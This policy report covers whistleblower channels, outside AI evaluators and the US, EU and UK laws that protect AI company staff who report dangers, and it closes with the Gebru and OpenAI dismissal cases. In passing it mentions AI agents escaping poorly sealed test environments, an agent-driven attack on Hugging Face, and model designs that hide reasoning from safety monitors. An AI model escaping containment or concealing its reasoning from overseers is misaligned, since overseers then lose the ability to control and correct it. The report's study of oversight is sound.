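Companies in other industries have used these systems for much longer. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), examined more than a million reports that employees of US public companies made through systems run by NAVEX Global, a large hotline provider. They compared how much employees used each company's system with the fines and lawsuits the company later faced. Companies whose staff reported more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In a 2018 summary of the research, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years. An increase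 of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one with more reports than five-sixths of the others.

The link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits is good evidence against treating a hotline that gets few reports as a sign of a healthy company. A board that receives no reports should ask whether employees know about the channel and trust it. The link does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because employees may report more in companies where managers already listen, and those companies may get sued less for the same reason. The result also may not apply to AI, where a dangerous near miss might never lead to a lawsuit.

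Stubben and Welch later found that managers were about 48% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. An engineer who learned about the missing test from a colleague can therefore report it without having seen the records herself, as long as she says how she heard.

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether hotlines work by sending inquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 companies. He found that about a fifth had some obstacle that hindered reporting. Reading the companies' policies would not have revealed this, so a company should occasionally send test reports through its own system.

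AI companies could also publish figures on their internal whistleblowing systems. The Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are open about theirs, including through yearly statistics. It suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No AI company in its index earned any marks for measuring how well its system works.

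### Outside evaluators as a second route

An evaluator such as METR has the expertise to understand a concern about a model and does not report to the engineer's manager. It may be able to publish its findings. But it can't order the company to delay a release, it usually owes the company confidentiality, and it needs the company's permission to keep working there.

Until recently, most evaluators tested models and had little contact with staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often had limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

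Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that their account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

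On 15 October, Anthropic announced the broadest arrangement so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

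Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of its models) off limits to METR. The restriction on architecture could block an important kind of concern, because a design can itself make a model harder to control. Current models write out much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and safety staff use that text to catch misbehaviour. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned about new designs that might make models harder to understand. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could not describe such a design to METR. She might be able to say that monitoring was catching less than before, but it is unclear how much she could explain without discussing architecture.

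If Anthropic's lawyers ran the internal investigation of a disputed incident, METR might not be able to see what they found, because privileged information is excluded from its access.

Anthropic withholds designs because it sees a high risk of them leaking. This fear is reasonable, since METR also works with Anthropic's competitors and can be hacked. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

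OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research was more restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone accompanied them on site, and the computers OpenAI lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

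METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, but the two organisations had agreed that they could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions, so its terms may have varied or changed. Redactions can protect genuine secrets, but readers need to know whether the missing material would alter the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

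On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and must approve the researchers Transluce consults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. He also noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The engineer's complaint about a missing test would therefore be outside the scope of the assessments.

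Under its agreement, Apollo also cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This prevents an employee's mistake from becoming a published finding. But asking OpenAI to confirm a statement reveals that someone made it, and the company may know who attended the meeting. Employees would do better to tell Apollo where to find the evidence, so that it can verify the information itself.

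### What staff may tell an evaluator

Even broad access is of little use if employees do not know what they are allowed to say. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, which gives them clear general permission outside the excluded categories. Tomek Korbak, who was on the OpenAI team that worked with METR, says the company dismissed him for contacting a third party through "unsanctioned channels". OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and he called for clear rules on contact with auditors.

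Written rules would protect the company as well as its staff. An employee who has to guess may stay silent about a danger or give away a trade secret, and a company that dismisses someone over an unwritten rule will find it hard to show that the reason was genuine. The rules should settle at least these points:

- **People and subjects:** which evaluators staff may talk to, and which information is off limits, with examples of borderline cases.
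- **Means of contact:** which messaging services staff may use, and whether they may delete messages.
- **Privacy:** whether an employee can meet an evaluator without a manager present, and whether the company will learn who spoke.
- **Doubtful cases:** who can give permission in writing, and how quickly.
- **Mistakes:** what happens to an employee who reveals too much by accident and reports it at once.

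Privacy is likely to be the hardest point to agree on. One measure the companies and evaluators discussed in October was having company employees watch evaluators as they work. An observer could stop trade secrets from leaking, but would also see which employees came to talk. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. One compromise would be for evaluators to hold these interviews, remove names and other identifying details from their notes, and then let the company check the notes for trade secrets.

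## Which laws protect an AI employee who reports a danger

In the United States, an employer may generally dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids, so an employee who raises a concern through the right channel can still lose her job for it unless a statute covers her report. Most of the statutes that apply to private companies protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law.

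Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that its environment for testing hacking agents is badly sealed, so an agent could get out and attack other organisations. No law sets a standard for such environments, so a badly sealed one doesn't break the law. The engineer could tell her manager, a regulator or a reporter. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had warned a government body about such a danger before the Hugging Face attack.

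The descriptions below are general information, not legal advice. How the laws apply depends on the facts of each case, and some deadlines for filing a complaint are only a few months long, so an employee should talk to an employment lawyer before reporting outside the company.

### The laws in force

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
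| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Reinstatement, lost pay and other damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a suspected breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate | A court order against the retaliation, legal fees, and any remedy under other laws |
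| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A suspected breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages in the worst cases |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, legal costs |
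| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who reports to the SEC in writing | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double lost pay, legal costs, and possibly an award |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | A suspected breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, an authority or, under conditions, the public | Compensation and temporary court orders, under national law |

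Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code matters most in practice, because most of the leading American developers are headquartered there. LawAI, an AI law research group, calls it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies. The section protects an employee even if she is wrong about the law, as long as she had reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code requires the employee to suspect a breach of the law. An engineer who learns that an AI agent has broken into another company can reasonably suspect a computer crime. If she warns a month earlier that this could happen, she may have nothing unlawful to report. The section therefore protects employees better after an accident than before one. California courts also let people sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but the policy must come from a constitution,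 a statute or a regulation, so these suits don't fill the gap for early warnings.

A 2022 amendment to New York's whistleblower law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has done nothing illegal. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as when the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect the company to destroy evidence. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state that goes this far, but Illinois has had a similar test since 2025. Both laws are of limited use to AI employees who work in San Francisco.

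Congress has usually passed whistleblower laws one industry at a time, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Both protect people who report financial wrongdoing, so an AI employee can use them only if her concern has a financial side. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff of listed companies with AI products if their report involves securities fraud, fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules.

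The engineer's concern would have a financial side if her company had told investors that its tests were secure after its own staff had warned that they were not. Sarbanes-Oxley would then protect a report to her manager, but she would have only 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. Dodd-Frank would give her years to sue, but the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so she couldn't use it if she had told only her manager before the company dismissed her.

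Sarbanes-Oxley covers Google and Meta because their shares trade publicly. It generally does not cover private companies. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing by early October 2026, and the law would protect its staff once the listing went through. Dodd-Frank can apply to private companies because they also sell shares to investors.

### The two limits of SB 53

California's SB 53 is the only one of these American laws written for AI. It protects some reports of dangers that break no law, and it forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent those reports. But the danger must be extreme, and only employees in certain jobs are protected when they report it.

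The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, the same threshold as for incident reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is this large. Even so, few foreseeable accidents would qualify. If the engineer had predicted the Hugging Face attack exactly, SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because the attack injured nobody and its known cost was far below $1 billion.

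SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The final wording leaves out many people who might see a danger first, such as a contractor who tests models or a product engineer who reads an alarming message.

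It is also unclear exactly which employees SB 53 covers. An engineer who maintains test environments arguably manages the risk of a model escaping, but her company could reply that this is the safety team's job. She may not know whether she is covered until a court decides. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, so a company that sends her this notice individually will find it hard to argue later that she isn't covered.

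The narrow drafting has a reasonable justification. SB 53 supplements section 1102.5, and it made several safety failures illegal, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Any employee in California, whatever her job, can now report those failures under section 1102.5. The two limits matter only when the company has broken no law. Without some threshold in those cases, an employee could turn an ordinary disagreement about engineering into a protected report and send confidential designs to officials. Staff who work on risk are also better able than others to tell a serious danger from a misunderstanding.

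The drafters also had a political reason to keep the law narrow. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill that would have protected contractors and advisers, and another broad bill would protect no one if he vetoed it too.

This argument supports the threshold better than it supports the limit on which jobs are covered. An employee already needs reasonable cause for her belief, which excludes guesses by people who don't understand the system. She can report only to officials or to someone inside the company, so her report would not reveal the company's secrets to the public. If a contractor has good evidence that a model could kill 50 people, it is hard to see why the company should be free to punish her for telling the attorney general.

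Even for a covered employee, protection under SB 53 depends on who receives the report. The law lists the attorney general and federal authorities, but not the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports. An employee who warns only that office about a danger that breaks no law may therefore lose the protection.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied fully to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects reports of breaches rather than of every danger, but European law makes more dangers illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure their models adequately. An engineer could reasonably believe that a badly sealed test environment breaches those duties, although the company might answer that the act exempts research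 on models not yet on the market. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so she has an argument even if the company has followed their wording.

Employees can report directly to the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. The office can ask questions through the tool's encrypted inbox without learning who sent the report. For the first eight months, users relied mainly on anonymity for protection, because the EU Whistleblower Directive did not yet fully cover the AI Act.

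The directive is the only law in the table that protects some disclosures to the press. An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation.

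These rights work through the national laws of the member states, so they mostly help people who work in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report through the AI Office's tool, but a European court would struggle to make her Californian employer take her back. Google DeepMind's London staff fall under British law. It protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken the law. The conditions for going to the press are much stricter.

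### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would protect AI employees nationwide who report dangers that break no law. Its main sponsor is Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who wrote to Sam Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's contracts.

The bill would protect an employee who reports a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect her if she reports a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art technology. In each case she would need only a reasonable belief that her report is true.

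The "substantial and specific danger" standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. For example, Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 it ruled that her warning about safety on a busy parkway qualified, and she got her job back the following year.

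The engineer could meet this test if she can describe the gap in the test environment and the agents likely to find it within weeks. A researcher who believes that AI systems may escape human control in ten years would have much more trouble, because a court could call the harm speculative or too distant. The bill would therefore help people who report specific failures more than those who object to the industry's general direction.

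As worded, the bill protects an employee who reports a failure to respond to a danger, but not one who reports the danger itself. If the engineer is the first person to notice the gap, the company has not yet failed to respond to it when she tells her manager. A court might well read the bill generously, since the company built the unsafe environment, but the company's lawyers could argue that her first warning was not protected. The clause on security lapses might help her, because it doesn't mention danger or a failure to respond. She could report the gap under that clause if an outsider could use it to steal an advanced model.

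The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Covering contractors matters because, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* notes, AI companies use contract labour to train models, evaluate their safety and run infrastructure. Former employees need protection because a company can punish them too. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from excluding a whistleblower from a share sale years after she left.

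It also covers far more than frontier developers. An "employer" is almost anyone in business who pays a worker, and the definition of AI includes most machine learning, apart from common products such as word processors. The law could protect a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system at her hospital. Businesses that merely use AI may object to this breadth, and a bill limited to the companies that build the most capable models might have been easier to pass.

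An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. An engineer on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in doubled pay. Someone who found a similar job within a month would receive little doubled pay, and compensation for lost equity might be worth more to her.

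Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the federal AI whistleblower bill would give whistleblowers six years to file a claim. That limit applies to the lawsuit, but an employee must first complain to the Labor Department. For that complaint, the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. Unless Congress sets a different limit, an employee who waited a year could miss the deadline for the complaint.

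Under the bill, no contract could take these rights away. A company could not require an employee to go through private arbitration before seeking relief from the department or a court. LawAI thinks the bill has almost everything a good AI whistleblower law needs.

AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes several changes, including letting an employee get a court order as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The order could keep her in her job while the case continues, whereas reinstatement several years later may be worthless in a field that changes so quickly. The amendments would also forbid employers to use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. The AWPA's current text lets an employee defeat such a clause after the company has punished her, but it doesn't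 directly penalise a company for using the clause to frighten people into silence.

AIWI's most contentious proposal would protect employees who go public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The current bill protects reports to superiors, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, but not to newspapers. Companies could reasonably fear that staff would reveal trade secrets or unpatched flaws, and publication can't be undone. But if the official recipients decline to act, an employee who believes people are about to be hurt has no other protected way to report the danger. The EU's conditions for going public show that a law can protect some public disclosures without protecting every leak.

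### The bill's path through Congress

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, argued that technology companies know far more than regulators about the harms of their products, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. But as of June 2026, Legisletter showed no further action.

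That month Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They describe the amendment's protection for contractors as an improvement, but the 2025 bill already covers contractors.

In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess. This procedure is fast, but a single lawmaker can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and it isn't clear who objected. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's was probably one of them, which would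 mean that members of his own party stopped it. Their reasons are also unclear. They may not oppose protecting whistleblowers, since senators can also object because a bill has skipped its committee or because they want to change the wording.

The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill, mostly on exports of AI chips. It was still unclear whether the final version would include the whistleblower amendment.

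If neither text passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again. Democrats will then control both houses (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). That should help the bill, which had several Democratic sponsors from the start, though Senate Republicans or the president could still block it.

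### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a much larger proposal, also included protection for whistleblowers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Sayidali and colleagues praise its whistleblower provisions only with reservations and consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

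For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules for the most capable models in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the federal government would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

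If the federal law overrode SB 53's employee provisions and had weaker ones, an employee in California would have less protection than before. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive, because they govern employers in general, not model development. The risk would be smaller under Trahan's later plan, which would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Grassley's bill avoids the problem because it doesn't override state law.

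Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so the two proposals may not conflict. Congress could pass the whistleblower bill while it still debates the states' role, which may be the best reason to keep the proposals separate.

### Paying whistleblowers

Protection from retaliation at best puts an employee back where she was before she reported. Some laws go further and pay people for information, though Grassley's bill does not. The SEC gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act lets someone sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep a share of what the government recovers. An employee might use it if her company lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract.

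New York City may create a law for AI whistleblowers. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a proposal by the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, to give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies part of any fines or penalties recovered. The council held a hearing on it and related bills on 5 October. One of those bills would require third-party validation of some AI systems before companies deploy them in the city, and a whistleblower who reported a breach of that requirement could receive part of any resulting fine.

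Rewards make the most sense where reporting can end a career, because winning a lawsuit doesn't make other companies willing to hire the whistleblower. Critics worry that employees will skip internal channels, or wait for a small violation to grow so that they can collect a larger reward. The SEC reduces the first risk by counting an employee's use of internal channels in her favour when it sets the award.

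Rewards may be too small to persuade AI researchers to report a danger. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so if California paid out 30% of that, the whistleblower would receive $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo believed he was giving up nearly $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. A reward also requires a violation and a fine, so under Menin's proposal an engineer worried about a lawful test environment would get nothing, however serious the danger.

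### The engineer's three choices

The table applies each law to the engineer, assuming that she works where the law applies and reasonably believes what she reports.

| Law | She tells her manager | She tells a regulator | She tells a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 1102.5 | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| California SB 53 | Protected if her job qualifies and the risk is catastrophic | The same, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No protection |
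| New York 740 | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | The same, usually after trying to tell the company | No protection |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No protection, unless she also suspects fraud on investors | The same | No protection |
| Dodd-Frank | No protection | No protection, unless she reports a suspected securities violation to the SEC | No protection |
| EU directive | Protected if she believes the company is breaching the AI Act or defeating its purpose | The same | The same, but only if official reporting fails or an exception applies |
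| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably protected, though a first warning is open to dispute | Protected if the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No protection |

An AI company employee who works in San Francisco and has no responsibility for safety may have no protection when she reports a danger, no matter whom she tells. If she did the same job in the company's New York office, the law would protect her when she told her manager and probably when she went to a regulator afterwards.

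Before reporting in California, she should read her company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's controls. If the framework promises sealed test environments and her test environment isn't sealed, the company may be breaking SB 53. Section 1102.5 would then protect her for reporting a suspected violation, whatever her job and however small the danger. She should cite the relevant passage of the framework so that the company can't describe her report as a difference of opinion about engineering.

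For an employee in the United States, telling a reporter is the most dangerous way to report a danger, because no American law in the table protects her for it. The constitutional right to free speech limits the government, but it doesn't stop a private company from dismissing her. The company may also sue her for breaching her confidentiality agreement. A newspaper can promise not to name her, but this helps only if the company can't work out who she is.

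None of the American laws in the table lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, so an Anthropic employee who talks to METR relies on the company's permission. If an OpenAI employee without permission tells an outside safety organisation about a danger that breaks no law, probably no whistleblower statute protects them.

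## How to judge whether a dismissal was retaliation

An employee whose report the law protects can still lose her case, because she must also prove that the report contributed to her dismissal. Companies almost never admit that it did. Judges and juries have to infer the connection from dates, e-mails and the treatment of other staff, and the company holds most of that evidence.

### What the employee must prove

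Suppose the engineer who reported a skipped safety test loses her job three weeks later, and her company says it dismissed her for a false expense claim. To win a retaliation case, she must show that each of four things is more likely than not:

1. She made a report that the law protects. In California hers would probably qualify if the company's published safety framework had promised the test.
2. Someone who influenced the dismissal knew or suspected that she had made the report. If she reported anonymously and nobody worked out who she was, the company can't have punished her for it. A company doesn't escape by having an uninformed executive sign the papers if a manager who did know pushed for the dismissal. California's section 1102.5 also covers an employer that acts because it believes someone may report in future.
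3. The company punished her. Dismissal counts, and so can a demotion or a pay cut. A resignation usually counts only if the company had made conditions so bad that a reasonable person would have left.
4. The report helped to cause the punishment. Most of the argument in a typical case is about this link.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 1102.5 and SB 53, the employee's report only has to be a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if it wasn't the main reason. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the same test.

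An employee does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, said colleagues had pressed him to slant his research. UBS later dismissed him and said it was cutting costs. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that, under Sarbanes-Oxley, he did not need to prove that UBS had a retaliatory motive. An appeals court has since ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a factor counts if it "tended to affect" the decision. In that court's view, the whistleblowing must actually have affected the decision.

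Even if the engineer proves all four points, the company can still win by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. It must show this by "clear and convincing" evidence, which means showing that its claim is highly probable. This standard is harder to meet than the engineer's, but easier than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial.

An employee who broke a rule can still be a victim of retaliation. The company has to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the report, and having grounds for dismissal is not enough. If it had dismissed three other people over similar expense claims, and none of them had reported anything, it would probably succeed. If it normally asked people to pay the money back, it would probably fail, even if the engineer's claim was false.

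Courts use an older method for some other laws, including New York's section 740. The company only has to state a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. The California Supreme Court rejected that method for section 1102.5 in 2022, in a case brought by Wallen Lawson, a paint company's sales representative who said his manager had told him to spoil slow-selling paint by mixing the wrong colours. The court ruled that Lawson did not have to prove that the company's stated reason, his poor performance, was false.

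### Signs of pretext

Evidence of pretext still helps an employee in California, because a company that gives a false reason may be hiding an unlawful one.

| Sign | Why it suggests pretext | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal came soon after the report | The report may have prompted it | The company had already begun to discipline her, or something else happened in between |
| The company's reasons changed | People usually remember why they dismissed someone | The company added detail but kept the same reason |
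| The company put nothing in writing | Managers may have wanted to avoid a record that others could check | Lawyers often advise companies to say little, and internal records may exist |
| Other staff did the same thing and kept their jobs | The rule was not the real reason | Their conduct was less serious, or equally outspoken colleagues kept their jobs too |
| The company skipped its usual steps | It may have wanted her gone quickly | It feared that she would leak or destroy something |

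Timing is the easiest sign of retaliation for an outsider to check. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected complaints, but the employer can rebut this by giving a lawful reason. The Supreme Court wrote in 2001 that a gap of 20 months between complaint and punishment suggested no link. Timing can mislead, because an employee who expects to lose her job may hurry to make a report first.

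How the company treated other staff is usually better evidence. When two people break the same rule and the company dismisses only the one who reported a danger, the comparison is close to an experiment. But outsiders seldom hear about the colleague who kept their job.

Proving that the stated reason for a dismissal was a pretext does not always prove retaliation. A company might invent a reason to get rid of someone its managers dislike, which is often lawful. Managers might also sincerely believe a false accusation. Firing an engineer for a leak that somebody else committed is unjust, but it is not retaliation if her managers honestly thought she was guilty and her earlier report played no part.

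### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 was the first dispute of this kind in AI to attract wide attention. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. Google told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, or remove its employees' names from the paper. She set conditions and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. She also sent colleagues an e-mail criticising the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the e-mail were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

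Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Her argument is stronger than Google's, because she had offered to discuss a leaving date, which is not the same as resigning, and Google chose the date. But Google could fairly say that she had given it an ultimatum.

Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said Timnit Gebru had submitted her paper on large language models for internal review a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks. Several colleagues replied publicly that Google rarely enforced this rule. If they were right, Google treated her differently from other authors, although it also objected to what the paper left out. A lawsuit over the paper would still have been difficult because the paper criticised a lawful technology and did not report a breach of the law. Google reviewed how it had handled her departure and changed some procedures, but did not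 publish the findings.

### The three researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety, and they say they had objected internally to new designs that would let models write out less of their reasoning.

The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of what came before. That summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Greenblatt. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets.

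Greenblatt was also working for METR, helping it read the agents' logs from the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". The report led Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to publish questions to OpenAI on 9 September, including how the company had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight. Both terms refer to computation that a model repeats internally without writing it out.

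Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of being the source and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

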